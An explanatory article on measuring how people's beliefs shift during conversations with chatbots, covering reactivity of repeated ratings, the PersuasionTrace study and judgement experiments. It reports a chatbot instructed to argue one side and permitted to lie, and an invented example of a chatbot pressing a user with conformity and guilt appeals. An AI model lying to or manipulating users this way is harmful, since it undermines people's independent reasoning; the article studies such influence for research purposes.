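# Measuring what a person believes during a conversation with an AI without changing it

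## What is measured, and how a question can change it

Conversations with chatbots can change what people believe. To study this, researchers have people discuss a claim with a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and ask how far they agree with the claim. Most studies ask once before the conversation and once after it. This pre/post design can show that a belief changed, but finding out when it changed requires measurements during the conversation. Researchers can either interrupt to ask about the belief or infer it from the person's messages. However, a question may change the belief or the answers that come after it, and people do not always write what they believe.

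### What two ratings leave out

In an invented conversation, a chatbot argues that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre at rush hour. The conversation has four turns, each consisting of one message from the chatbot and the person's reply. Ines, who drives to work, opposes the charge and at the start rates her agreement at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. In its first message, the chatbot gives traffic figures from a city that has such a charge. Ines objects that low-paid workers would suffer, and in the second message the chatbot describes discounts for them. In the third, it tells her that nearly everyone in her town now supports the charge and that those who still oppose it look selfish. In the fourth, it sums up. Ines then rates her agreement at 65.

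Jonas and Mara go through the same conversation, and they too start at 20 and finish at 65. Suppose it were possible to see their beliefs after every turn:

| | Before | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Jonas | 20 | 20 | 20 | 65 | 65 |
| Mara | 20 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 65 |

A pre/post study would record a 45-point change for each of them. Yet Ines made two thirds of her move in response to the traffic figures and the discounts, Jonas did not move until he heard what his neighbours thought, and Mara went well past 65 and then came partway back. Someone who rose to 60 and then returned to 20 would appear in the data as unaffected by the chatbot.

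Real trajectories vary in these ways. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for a rating after every chatbot message. About half of the participants' ratings barely changed, while the rest shifted early and then drifted partly back. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested persuasive dialogues that included a second AI agent playing someone being persuaded. Participants' acceptance jumped between the second and third turns in two of the four conditions, but did not rise significantly at that point in a third.

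Most large studies have not measured when during a conversation opinions change. In the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a language model for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The study measured persuasion as the difference between their average opinion afterwards and that of people who had had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, a gap of 2.94 percentage points. The back-and-forth therefore added to the persuasive effect, but a comparison of final opinions cannot show which turns were responsible.

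The same gap limits *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which looked for manipulation directly. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after learning about a topic. Those who learned by talking to the model exchanged at least five turns with it. In the experiments on public policy, a second language model also searched the chatbot's messages for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Because each person gave only two ratings, the researchers could relate these cues only to the change over the whole conversation. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the chatbot's direction. Guilt may put people off, or the chatbot may equally have turned to guilt with people who were not changing their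 minds. Knowing the order of events would help to separate these explanations, but ratings taken only before and after the conversation do not record it.

### Why the turn matters for judging manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". For Moti Gorin, it is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. On views like these, the fault lies in how a belief changed, so a final rating of 65 doesn't show whether the process was manipulative.

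Part of this judgement does not require measuring belief. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which a manipulative attempt does whether or not it succeeds, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt changes a person's belief or action to their detriment. The transcript is enough to show that the third message to Ines and Jonas appeals to conformity and guilt. But to hold that message responsible for Jonas's new opinion, we have to know that he had not changed his mind before it arrived.

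Knowing the turn at which a belief changed does not establish what caused the change or whether it was manipulative. Jonas may have changed his mind after the third message because he had needed time to absorb the traffic figures, not because of that message. Nagging works by repetition and may have no decisive turn. Some appeals to feeling, such as graphic warnings about smoking, are not obviously manipulative even when they give no new information. A belief trajectory (the series of belief values before, during and after the conversation) shows which messages deserve a closer look, but someone must then assess those messages on their merits.

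### Belief, self-report, expressed stance and inferred stance

The table above listed the beliefs of three invented people, but researchers cannot observe real people's beliefs directly. They infer them from other things they can observe, so it helps to distinguish four quantities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. A person can have this attitude without thinking about the matter at the time. Here, belief means how far a person privately accepts a stated claim, written as a number from 0 to 100. The number is a simplification. In formal work on degrees of belief, it is tied to the bets a person should accept, so someone who is 75% sure of a claim should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true. Nobody can settle a bet on whether cities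 should charge drivers, so a 65 for that claim measures strength of agreement, not probability.

A self-report is the number a person gives when asked how far they agree. Expressed stance is the position a person's messages convey to the other party, whether or not the person privately holds it. Both can differ from what the person believes, for serious or trivial reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the serious example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. People also grant a point for the sake of argument, to see where it leads. Inferred stance is the position a reader assigns to the person based on the text. The reader may be a human coder, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) or a language-model judge (a language model instructed to read a conversation and label or score something in it).

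All four can differ at the same moment. After the second message, Jonas's belief is still 20. He finds it rude to contradict flatly, so he writes "fair point, the discounts would help", which conveys mild agreement, perhaps a 60. When the researchers then interrupt to ask for a number, he answers 30, because he has just conceded something and feels he should not go as low as 20. Later, a language-model judge reads the conversation, mistakes "fair point" for a change of mind and scores him at 75. The judge would also date his change to the second turn, although it came at the third. A better judge might score him at 60. The remaining gap between 60 and 20 comes from Jonas's politeness, and his messages may contain no sign of it.

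### Disturbing the belief, or only the report

Measurement reactivity is any change in a person that comes from measuring them. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, include changes in behaviour, in emotions and in the data that people provide about themselves. In randomized studies, for example, people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who had not. In medical trials the resulting bias is often small enough to ignore. French and colleagues worry more about brief treatments, where participants may spend more time on measurement than on treatment. A nine-minute chat with a rating after every message is closer to that situation than most trials are.

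Reactivity can be a change in a person's state or a change in how they report it. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that prompts people for ratings many times over days or weeks, makes this distinction. Similarly, a question about a belief can cause belief disturbance, where it changes the belief, or report disturbance, where it changes only later answers.

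A question could disturb a belief because answering it requires a person to understand the claim, recall what they know, form a judgement and choose a number. Someone who would have given the chatbot's message little thought may now consider it carefully, or may commit to a number and then feel bound to defend it. Report disturbance requires only that the person remember an earlier answer, such as 30, and stay near it. This tendency to keep later answers in line with earlier ones is called consistency pressure.

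People can remember an earlier answer well enough for it to influence a later one. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, asked 1,858 members of a German survey panel two questions with eleven-point scales, then asked them to reproduce their answers after about 20 minutes of other questions. Respondents gave the exact scale point in 60.8% of cases, and in 52.8% when the question was about a belief. Not all of that is memory, since a person with a stable opinion can choose the same point again without recalling it. On belief questions, those who said they remembered were right 54.5% of the time and those who said they did not were right 44.4% of the time, so memory may account for only about ten points. The experiment also did not test whether people let a remembered answer influence the next one. In a chatbot study, the previous answer is only a minute or two old, so people may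 recall it more often.

Besides the influence of old answers, repeated questioning can affect a report in other ways. Stone and colleagues describe a study in which people became markedly faster at answering over their first nine prompts, and other research in which people came to interpret the same questions differently when asked them again.

An example with invented numbers shows what each kind of disturbance does. If nobody asked Ines anything, her belief would again go from 20 to 35, 50, 60 and then 65. In this example, researchers ask her about it before the conversation and after every turn.

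Suppose first that the questions affect only her reports, and that each report mixes 70% of her current belief with 30% of her previous report. She answers 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 20 = 30.5 after the first turn and 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30.5 = 44.2 after the second. Suppose instead that she reports truthfully, but each question makes her more guarded, so her belief then moves a fifth less than it otherwise would. It moves by 12, 12, 8 and 4 points instead of 15, 15, 10 and 5.

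| | Before | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief if nobody asks | 20 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Report disturbance: her belief | 20 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Report disturbance: her reports | 20 | 30.5 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| Belief disturbance: her belief and her reports | 20 | 32 | 44 | 52 | 56 |

Under report disturbance, Ines still ends up believing 65, and her last report is only about three points too low. But her reports lag behind her belief, so some of the movement caused by earlier messages is attributed to later ones. The first message appears to have moved her by 10.5 points when it moved her by 15, and the last by 6.8 when it moved her by 5. Under belief disturbance, each message still accounts for the correct share of the movement, but Ines leaves the study at 56, nine points below where the conversation alone would have taken her.

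A pre/post design has the same problem. If researchers asked someone only at the start and the end, and the same 30% pull applied, that person would report 51.5 at the end while believing 65. Rettig and colleagues warn that such studies may therefore underestimate a treatment's effect.

Researchers who question everyone at every turn see only one row of reports from the table. Suppose the row is 32, 44, 52, 56. Three explanations fit it equally well. The questions may have held back the person's belief, which the person reported truthfully. The questions may not have affected the belief, which ran 37.1, 49.1, 55.4, 57.7, but the person reported it with the 30% pull towards earlier answers. Or the questions may have affected neither the belief nor the reports. More participants would make the averages more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

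The ambiguity persists even where researchers can compute what people ought to conclude. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) discusses experiments in which people worked out what causes what in a small system and gave their judgement again after each test. Compared with an ideal learner who updates by the rules of probability, people were "sticky", often keeping the same answer while the evidence shifted. Bramley and colleagues' explanation is that people hold a single hypothesis and alter it piece by piece. Pressure to stay consistent across the repeated questions could also produce stickiness. Comparing people's answers with the ideal learner's shows whether they follow the evidence, but not whether they match what people privately thought.

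### Comparing groups

Stone and colleagues point out that separating real change from changed reporting requires an objective measure. Inner states seldom have one, but researchers can compare groups of people who are asked different questions or are asked them at different times.

Random assignment means placing each participant in a group by chance. Any differences between the groups before the experiment are therefore due to chance, and they tend to be smaller when the groups are larger.

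Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the difference between two groups into a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average). If one group averages 62, another averages 56, and the standard deviation is 20, the standardized mean difference is 0.3. Estimates usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

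A control group shows what would have happened without the thing being tested, so the comparison depends on what that group does instead. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards with one-sided arguments to read, so their results concern what a chatbot adds beyond written arguments. To isolate the effect of asking, a study needs a control group whose members have the same conversation with the same chatbot but aren't interrupted with questions about their beliefs.

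## Asking for a number after every chatbot message

Researchers recorded people's reactions during a message long before chatbots existed. In the late 1930s, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and an executive at the broadcaster CBS developed a machine with buttons that radio listeners pressed to show how much they liked what they were hearing. *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (Mitchell, 2015) traces later versions of the machine, including the dials that focus groups now turn during election debates. In June 2007, CNN showed a live graph of a focus group's reactions under its online broadcast of a Democratic primary debate. The method is called continuous response measurement. It takes a reading every second without interrupting the speaker, so researchers can match a shift to the words that preceded it. *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages* (Maier,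 2013) reports that, according to such readings, the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder made no particular impression on viewers when he declared his love for his wife in a televised debate in 2005, although many commentators believed the declaration had a strong effect.

Viewers with dials and viewers with buttons react at similar moments. For one German debate in 2002, Maier reports a correlation between the two sets of readings of 0.39 overall and up to 0.69 at key points, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Assessing the Impact of Political Involvement on the Reliability and Validity* examined an online version, used outside the laboratory by 5,660 people during the 2017 German election campaign. It found that political involvement affected the quality of the data, but not enough to compromise the usual standards. Mitchell is more sceptical, noting that dial groups usually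 have fewer than 100 members and that each reading depends partly on the ones before it. For example, viewers who have been rating a programme highly may overlook a weak moment they would otherwise have marked down.

Maier also describes two experiments on whether the device affects viewers. Students watched excerpts from a 2009 regional debate with a dial, with buttons or with no device (21 people in one experiment and 29 in the other). The device made no difference to what people remembered when the candidates spoke calmly in turn, but people with a device remembered less when the candidates argued fiercely. Yet the people who used one did not, on average, think it had distracted them. These experiments tested memory, not opinion, but they suggest that participants may not notice when a measurement affects them.

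In a chatbot conversation, researchers can ask a full question in the pause after each message, so they don't need to measure people while they are listening. Moore and colleagues built PersuasionTrace, a web platform for experiments, to do this.

### Six ratings in nine minutes

Moore and colleagues recruited English-speaking Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. A standard session has five steps:

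1. The participant reads a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100.
2. The software assigns the chatbot a side. It argues for the claim if the rating is 50 or lower, and against it if the rating is higher.
3. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, sends a message of at most 300 characters. Its instructions tell it to argue only for its assigned side and allow it to lie.
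4. The participant answers the same 0–100 question again and also writes a reply.
5. After four such turns, the participant answers the question one last time.

Each person therefore gives six ratings. The median session in the text-based groups took 9 minutes and 16 seconds, or about one rating every minute and a half.

The chatbot pushes some people up the scale and others down. To combine them, Moore and colleagues calculate how far each person moved in the chatbot's direction:

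change = s × (last rating − first rating)

Here s is 1 if the chatbot argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against it. Ines, who went from 20 to 65, would score 45. If the chatbot argued against the claim, someone who went from 80 to 60 would score −1 × (60 − 80) = 20, and someone who went from 80 to 90 would score −10.

Choosing the side this way always leaves the chatbot at least 50 points of room, but it can also make random variation look like persuasion. People's answers vary a little even when their opinions don't, so someone who would usually say 50 might say 42 at the start. The chatbot then argues for the claim, and if the person returns to 50, the change counts as 8 points of persuasion. The same happens if someone starts at 58, the chatbot argues against the claim, and the person returns to 50. This effect is called regression to the mean. A control group that discusses something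 else shows how much of the measured change comes from it.

### Who moved, and when

Moore and colleagues analysed 255 completed conversations, one per participant, from five groups:

| Group | People | Conversation | Ratings of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | Four turns of text about a general claim | 6 |
| Personal | 106 | Two to ten turns of text about a decision in the person's own life | 4 to 12 |
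| Audio | 24 | Four turns of speech, with a transcript on screen | 6 |
| Related beliefs | 84 | Four turns of text about the social media claim | 6 |
| Control | 9 | Four turns of text about an unrelated topic | 6 |

People in the personal group described a decision they were facing, and a language model turned it into a claim such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." Those in the control group rated one claim while discussing another, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

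The standard, personal and audio groups all moved further in the chatbot's direction than the controls did. After correcting for three comparisons, chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand times for the standard and personal groups, and about twice in a thousand for the audio group. This is good evidence that arguing about a claim moves people's ratings more than chatting about pets does, but weaker evidence of how much more, because there were only nine controls. A 45-point change in one control's rating would have shifted the control group's average by five points. Moore and colleagues also filled some groups at different times and by quota instead of random assignment, so they advise caution in comparing them.

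The finding that half of the participants barely changed their ratings comes only from the 84 people who discussed social media. Moore and colleagues used a standard algorithm to sort these people's rating trajectories into two clusters by similarity. The ratings of the 44 people in one cluster moved by an average of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings of the other 40 moved by an average of 0.437, shifting early, drifting partly back and then settling.

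The two clusters don't show that there are two kinds of people, because the researchers set the number of clusters at two. The algorithm would have divided the participants in two even if they had ranged smoothly from immovable to very persuadable. Moore and colleagues say that the clusters mostly reflect how far people moved overall, and that distinguishing subtler patterns of timing will take more data. Of the 84 participants, 54 began at 65 or higher, so most of these trajectories come from people who already believed what GPT-5 was arguing against.

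Ratings after every message could show what kind of message came just before a change, but Moore and colleagues have not yet used them that way. They had a language model score each GPT-5 message for its use of logic, emotion and the speaker's own authority, then averaged the scores over the conversation and compared them with the total change. In the standard group, people moved less when the chatbot relied more on its own authority. The same was true in 750 debates from an earlier experiment by other researchers. Among the 84, the chatbot used more emotional language with people in the cluster that moved further. As with Akbulut and colleagues' finding about guilt, the order of events could matter, since a chatbot may start to claim expertise because its arguments are failing.

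### Every group answered the questions

The study can't measure the effect of the questions because it had no randomly assigned group that had the same conversation without the questions in the middle. All five groups, including the controls, rated their claim after every message. The controls differed only in what they talked about, so comparing them with the other groups shows how much arguments about a claim move people who are also answering questions about it. Researchers have used groups without the intermediate questions in other settings, such as the judging of criminal cases.

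Members of the personal group gave different numbers of ratings, but comparing them would not isolate the effect of asking for a rating. Each additional rating came with another message from GPT-5, so those who gave the most ratings had also seen the most arguments. Many of them had also chosen to keep talking, since participants could end the conversation after sending two messages. Any difference between them and the others could come from the messages or from the kind of person who continues.

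Participants were also told at the start that they would rate the claim after each message they received, and someone who expects this may read every message with the next rating in mind. Before and after the conversation, the 84 people in the related-beliefs group also rated several statements connected to the claim, for instance that constant use of social media feeds shortens people's attention spans. They had therefore considered reasons for and against the claim before GPT-5 sent its first message.

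This matters most for the shape of the trajectories. Suppose someone answers 80, 60, 45, 45 and 45. GPT-5's first two messages may have persuaded them and the others added nothing. Or their belief may have kept falling, to 35 and then 30, but they had settled on 45 and kept giving it. A partial drift back is also ambiguous. People may have thought of objections once the first impression wore off, or they may have been moving their answers back toward their first one. Even the cluster that barely moved could contain people who were changing their minds but did not want to contradict their first answer.

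The early movement is harder to dismiss as an effect of the repeated questions. If consistency pressure works like the 30% pull in the example with Ines, these participants moved even more at the beginning than they reported, and the later stability may not be real. A question could still have caused some of the early movement by making people think harder about the first message.

Moore and colleagues warn that asking repeatedly can change behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers stable. They also see promise in counterfactual questions about what a person would think if something had not happened, but these address a different bias, in how people report changes in their own beliefs.

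Asking for ratings could also change what the chatbot writes. If GPT-5 received Jonas's rating after its second message and he still rated the claim at 20, it might try a different approach, and he would then read messages he would not have seen without the question. The first rating does affect GPT-5's messages, because it determines which side the chatbot takes. Moore and colleagues' published instructions for GPT-5 contain none of the later ratings, but the researchers do not state whether the conversation text it received included them. A study of reactivity would have to withhold the later ratings from the chatbot, or the questions could change the conversation as well as the person.

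### Asking a copy of a simulated user

Researchers can question a simulated user without affecting the rest of the conversation, which they can't do with a real person such as Ines. Many studies of persuasion use a language model to play the person being persuaded. Such a model typically has no memory of the conversation apart from its text, which the software supplies again at every turn. A researcher can therefore copy the text after the second turn, add the question to the copy, record the answer and delete the copy. The original conversation then continues to the third turn without the question in it. Doing this after every turn would give a complete trajectory in which no question could affect a later answer.

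In the ordinary simulator that Moore and colleagues tested, the language model responds to each chatbot message by writing a reply and then a number for its current agreement, all in one output. If it has just written "fair point", it may produce a number to match. Asking a copy of the simulated user for the number would avoid this problem, but researchers could learn about people from the answers only if the simulated user's views changed as people's do.

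Simulated people did not match real people on several of Moore and colleagues' tests. In one, a language-model judge read 50 conversations with real people and 50 with each simulator, along with the ratings from every turn, and scored how human the party being persuaded seemed. Real people averaged 80.0 out of 100 and the ordinary simulator 64.7. A version that also received a description of how related beliefs support or undermine the claim did no better, at 64.2.

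In another test, Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a program that only asserted, every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. The ordinary simulator moved 7.6 points more in response to these assertions than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about whether governments should be allowed to censor the internet, it moved by less than a point when GPT-5 argued with it, but by 89 points when the program repeated its one sentence. When they ranked six persuaders by their effect on this simulator, the program came second, ahead of four advanced language models. They assume, plausibly, that people would not respond this way, but none of their human participants faced the program.

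The ordinary simulator also moved further in one direction than the other, for or against the same claim, by an average of 15 points. A researcher who used it to find out which messages change minds could end up studying the quirks of the language model instead of people's beliefs.

Moore and colleagues therefore built a simulator that stores its beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network. This is a set of statements with probabilities, linked so that a change in one can change the others. For the social media claim, one statement concerns attention spans, and another is that shorter attention spans and misinformation harm people's thinking. After each chatbot message, a language model splits it into arguments and rates their direction, relevance and style. A formula updates the probabilities, and a language model then writes a reply that fits them.

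The formula works on odds, which are the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. For an argument in favour of a statement, the software multiplies the odds by 1 + f × u. The value u measures how clearly the argument supports the chatbot's side. The value f combines the argument's relevance with how well its style suits the simulated person, who may respond to logic, emotion or authority. Suppose the simulated person gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, so the odds are 0.25. An argument with f = 0.3 and u = 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.24, which gives 0.31, or a probability of 23.7%. If the argument's style doesn't suit this person at all, f is zero and the odds stay the same.

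A bare assertion contains little that such a formula can use, and this simulator moved 6.9 points less in response to the assertions than to GPT-5. It scored 81.3 for seeming human, about the same as real people. Researchers can read its belief directly as a number, so they do not need to copy the simulator to ask what it believes. In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) similarly keep an explicit record of what each participant in a simulated debate believes. They point out that transcripts often do not show why a simulated speaker's position moved. The speaker may have responded to evidence, slipped out of its role, or echoed the other side.

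The Bayesian network's advantage over the ordinary simulator is less clear for predicting individual people's final beliefs. Moore and colleagues started each simulator with the beliefs of a real participant from the 84-person group and compared the final beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian network and 0.145 for the ordinary simulator. Predicting a participant's final beliefs from those of another participant with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues treat these small differences as a pilot result. The high score for seeming human also depends on how a language model represents human behavior.

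Every real person in these comparisons had answered the question after each message. If answering made their ratings steadier or changed their beliefs, a simulator that closely resembles them would reproduce those effects. Asking a copy of the simulated user does not solve this, because the simulated user would behave like someone who had been asked even if it never was.

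## Judging a murder case once or twelve times

Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, gave six groups of people the same information about a murder case but asked them for different numbers of judgements. In the case, Smith was charged with murdering Dixon, his flatmate of nine months. Dixon had died in bed from an overdose of sleeping pills, with a bottle of liquor and a half-filled glass beside him. The prosecution claimed that Smith had slipped the pills into the glass, while the defence claimed that Dixon had taken them deliberately.

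Participants judged whether Smith was likely to be guilty or innocent and briefly justified their answer. The next screen reminded them of their answer. They then read twelve pieces of evidence, all suggesting that Smith was guilty. For example, Dixon was engaged to be married, neighbours had heard the two men in heated conversation the evening before, and a pharmacist had recently sold Smith the pills. Each piece was weak on its own, and the instructions told participants to expect weak evidence from the prosecution only.

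One group judged the case again only after reading all twelve pieces. The other five groups also judged it along the way, after every 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 pieces. Each judgement came with the same request for a justification and the same reminder afterwards, so people who judged after every piece wrote thirteen justifications in about ten minutes.

Yearsley and Pothos recruited 450 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 95% of them first judged Smith innocent. The analysis excluded the other 5% and anyone who had not paid attention. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* (Yearsley and Pothos, 2016), a shorter report on the same experiment, gives the final number as 425.

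They measured survival, meaning whether a person who began with "innocent" gave that answer at every later judgement. People who face more questions have more chances to say "guilty", so if the questions had no effect, survival should stay level or fall as their number grows. Instead, it generally rose, with a dip in the group that judged the case after every piece of evidence. Survival required a final answer of "innocent", so groups with higher survival than the people questioned only once also gave final verdicts more favourable to Smith, although the evidence against him was the same.

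Yearsley and Pothos repeated the experiment with 581 people from another website and kept 516 in the analysis. This time, fewer people kept to "innocent" when there was one extra question halfway through than when there was none. Beyond one extra question, more people kept to "innocent" as the questions became more frequent. The replication supports the claim that frequent questions hold people to their first judgement, but a single extra question may make them more likely to change it.

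### An arrow that evidence turns and answers reset

Yearsley and Pothos predicted the rise with a model that uses the probability rules of quantum theory, the physics of atoms and particles. They used only the mathematics and did not suggest that quantum physics explains how the brain works.

We can represent a person's opinion as an arrow of length 1. When the arrow lies flat, the person is certain to answer "innocent", and when it stands upright, they are certain to answer "guilty". Each piece of evidence turns it a little further towards upright. At an angle g from flat, the arrow extends cos g horizontally and sin g vertically. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these two lengths add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of answering "innocent" (cos² g) and "guilty" (sin² g).

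The model's other rule is that answering resets the person's arrow. When someone whose arrow leans partway towards guilt says "innocent", the arrow drops back to flat, and the next piece of evidence has to turn it from there. In quantum theory, this reset is called collapse.

Suppose the twelve pieces of evidence together turn the arrow by 60 degrees. If the only question comes at the end, the chance of "innocent" is cos² 60°, or 0.25. If there is also a question halfway, the arrow turns by 30 degrees, the person answers "innocent" with a probability of cos² 30° = 0.75, and the arrow drops back. The second half of the evidence turns it by another 30 degrees, and the chance is again 0.75. The chance of "innocent" both times is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. With N evenly spaced questions, the general formula is

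chance of "innocent" every time = cos(g/N)^(2N)

| Questions | Turn before each question | Chance of "innocent" at each question | Chance of "innocent" at every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 30° | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 15° | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 5° | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The chance rises because small turns have very little effect. A turn of 10 degrees gives a 3% chance of switching to "guilty", and a turn of 5 degrees gives less than 1%. Halving the turn divides the chance of switching by about four but only doubles the number of questions, so the total risk of a switch falls by about half. As the number of questions grows, the total risk approaches zero and the opinion freezes. The equivalent in physics is the quantum Zeno effect, in which an unstable particle under continuous observation would never decay. The name comes from the ancient philosopher Zeno, who argued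 that an arrow in flight cannot be moving, because at each instant it is in one place.

Real people sometimes press the wrong button or answer carelessly, which weakens the effect. Suppose someone whose arrow is flat still has a 3% chance of answering "guilty" each time. The chance of avoiding such a slip is 0.97⁴, or 0.89, over four questions and only 0.69 over twelve. The table's figure for four questions then falls from 0.76 to about 0.67, and the figure for twelve falls from 0.91 to 0.63. Twelve questions now preserve the first answer less often than four do, because the additional slips outweigh the benefit of the extra resets. This is how the model accounts for the dip in the most questioned group.

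### How well the prediction held

To test the model, Yearsley and Pothos compared it with a classical model that differed only in lacking the reset. In the classical model, evidence changes opinions by the same amounts and people make the same slips, but answering a question leaves the opinion as it was. They estimated the overall force of the evidence, how quickly extra evidence loses its force and how often people slip. They used only each person's first judgement after seeing some evidence, because no intermediate question could have influenced it. They then used both models to predict the repeated judgements without further adjustment.

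The observed survival rates appear only in a graph, but the published values for the first experiment are enough to calculate what each model predicted:

| Judgements after seeing evidence | Pieces between judgements | People | Survival predicted by the quantum model | Survival predicted by the classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 76 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 6 | 71 | 55% | 49% |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 61% | 47% |
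| 4 | 3 | 70 | 64% | 46% |
| 6 | 2 | 71 | 66% | 43% |
| 12 | 1 | 64 | 61% | 36% |

The observed rates followed the quantum curve much more closely. Yearsley and Pothos report a Bayes factor of 340,000 in favour of the quantum model, meaning the results were 340,000 times more probable under that model than under the other. A separate comparison, which followed the most questioned group from one judgement to the next, gave a factor of 8.2 billion. The second experiment also clearly favoured the quantum model.

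These numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is. They are based on how closely each curve fits the group averages, and the main comparison has only six averages. For a group of 70 people with a survival rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points in either direction. The 8.2 billion is based on successive survival rates for the same 64 people, and each rate depends on the one before. Yearsley and Pothos also excluded one of the six first-judgement averages as an outlier when they estimated the three quantities.

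The classical model is also a weak comparison. It predicts a steep fall because it assumes a 3% chance of a slip at every question, but people who have just justified an answer and read a reminder of it may slip less often than that. Without the accumulating slips, the classical prediction would stay at around 51%, and the largest gap between the models would be about 15 points instead of 25. Chance can easily produce gaps of up to 16 points between two groups of 70. The rise across several groups, which partly reappeared in the replication, still suggests that frequent questioning slowed people's change of mind. The results are weaker evidence that it did so in the way the quantum model describes.

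The quantum model can explain the replication's dip after one extra question. Its estimates for the second experiment imply that evidence began to lose force after about six pieces, compared with about ten in the first. People who read all twelve pieces without a break therefore gave the last ones little weight. In the model, a question halfway also resets this loss of force, so the seventh piece counts as much as if it had been the first. That extra force outweighs the protection from a single reset, but not the protection from more frequent questions.

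### Memory, consistency and written reasons

The reset describes the pattern in people's answers, but not what happened in their minds. Someone who has answered "innocent" may remember that answer and want to appear consistent. Yearsley and Pothos accept that a classical model with such a memory could reproduce their results, but show that it would need two special features.

First, to match the quantum model, the memory would have to cancel everything the person had read before the question. In that model, someone who answers "innocent" halfway through is as hard to persuade with the remaining evidence as someone who has seen no evidence at all. A memory that only counted as one more reason to think Smith innocent would not have this effect.

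The second feature is that opinions near certainty must be especially hard to shift. If each of the twelve pieces of evidence gave people a 5% chance of switching, judging more often would not change the total chance. Frequent resets reduce switching only because a small amount of evidence has disproportionately little effect on someone who is sure. Yearsley and Pothos suspect that a classical model with both features would do little more than restate their own.

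A simple form of consistency pressure would not be enough either. Suppose that 40% of people privately come to think Smith guilty, at an even pace as they read, and that each time they are asked after changing their minds, there is a 50% chance that they still say "innocent". With one question at the end, 80% say "innocent": the 60% who never changed their minds and half of the 40% who did. With four evenly spaced questions, people who changed their minds early would have to say "innocent" several times against their own view, and only about 69% of all participants say it throughout. Survival therefore falls with more questions, even under considerable pressure to be consistent.

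Consistency pressure could make survival rise if the pressure grew with each repetition or was stronger when the last answer was more recent. The procedure makes both plausible. By the eighth question, a person in the most questioned group had written eight justifications, most likely all in Smith's favour, and had read eight reminders. Writing these justifications could have convinced them that he was innocent, which would be belief disturbance. They may equally have come to think him guilty but been reluctant to contradict eight of their own statements, which would be report disturbance. Yearsley and Pothos did not vary the justifications or the reminders, so their experiments can't separate these effects from the effect of giving a verdict.

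### What a choice does to the evidence that follows

Another possibility is that a judgement changes how much weight people give to evidence. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, using tasks in which the researchers knew exactly what evidence each person saw. In one, ten people watched two clouds of moving dots, one after the other, and estimated the average direction of the two. In the other, twenty people saw two sets of eight numbers and estimated the average of all sixteen.

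Between the two halves of each trial, participants were told either to make a choice, such as whether the average of the first eight numbers was above or below 50, or just to press a button that expressed no opinion. The instruction came after the first half, so they could not have watched that half differently in anticipation. Both kinds of trial included an interruption and a hand movement, so any difference between them must come from making or reporting the choice.

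After the neutral button press, the second half of the evidence influenced the final estimate more than the first half did, but after a choice the first half had more influence. The choice shifted weight from later to earlier evidence, while the total weight of the two halves hardly differed between the two kinds of trial and the estimates tracked the true average equally well overall. Participants could not have produced this shift by repeating their previous answer, because the choice had two options and the final estimate was a number or a direction.

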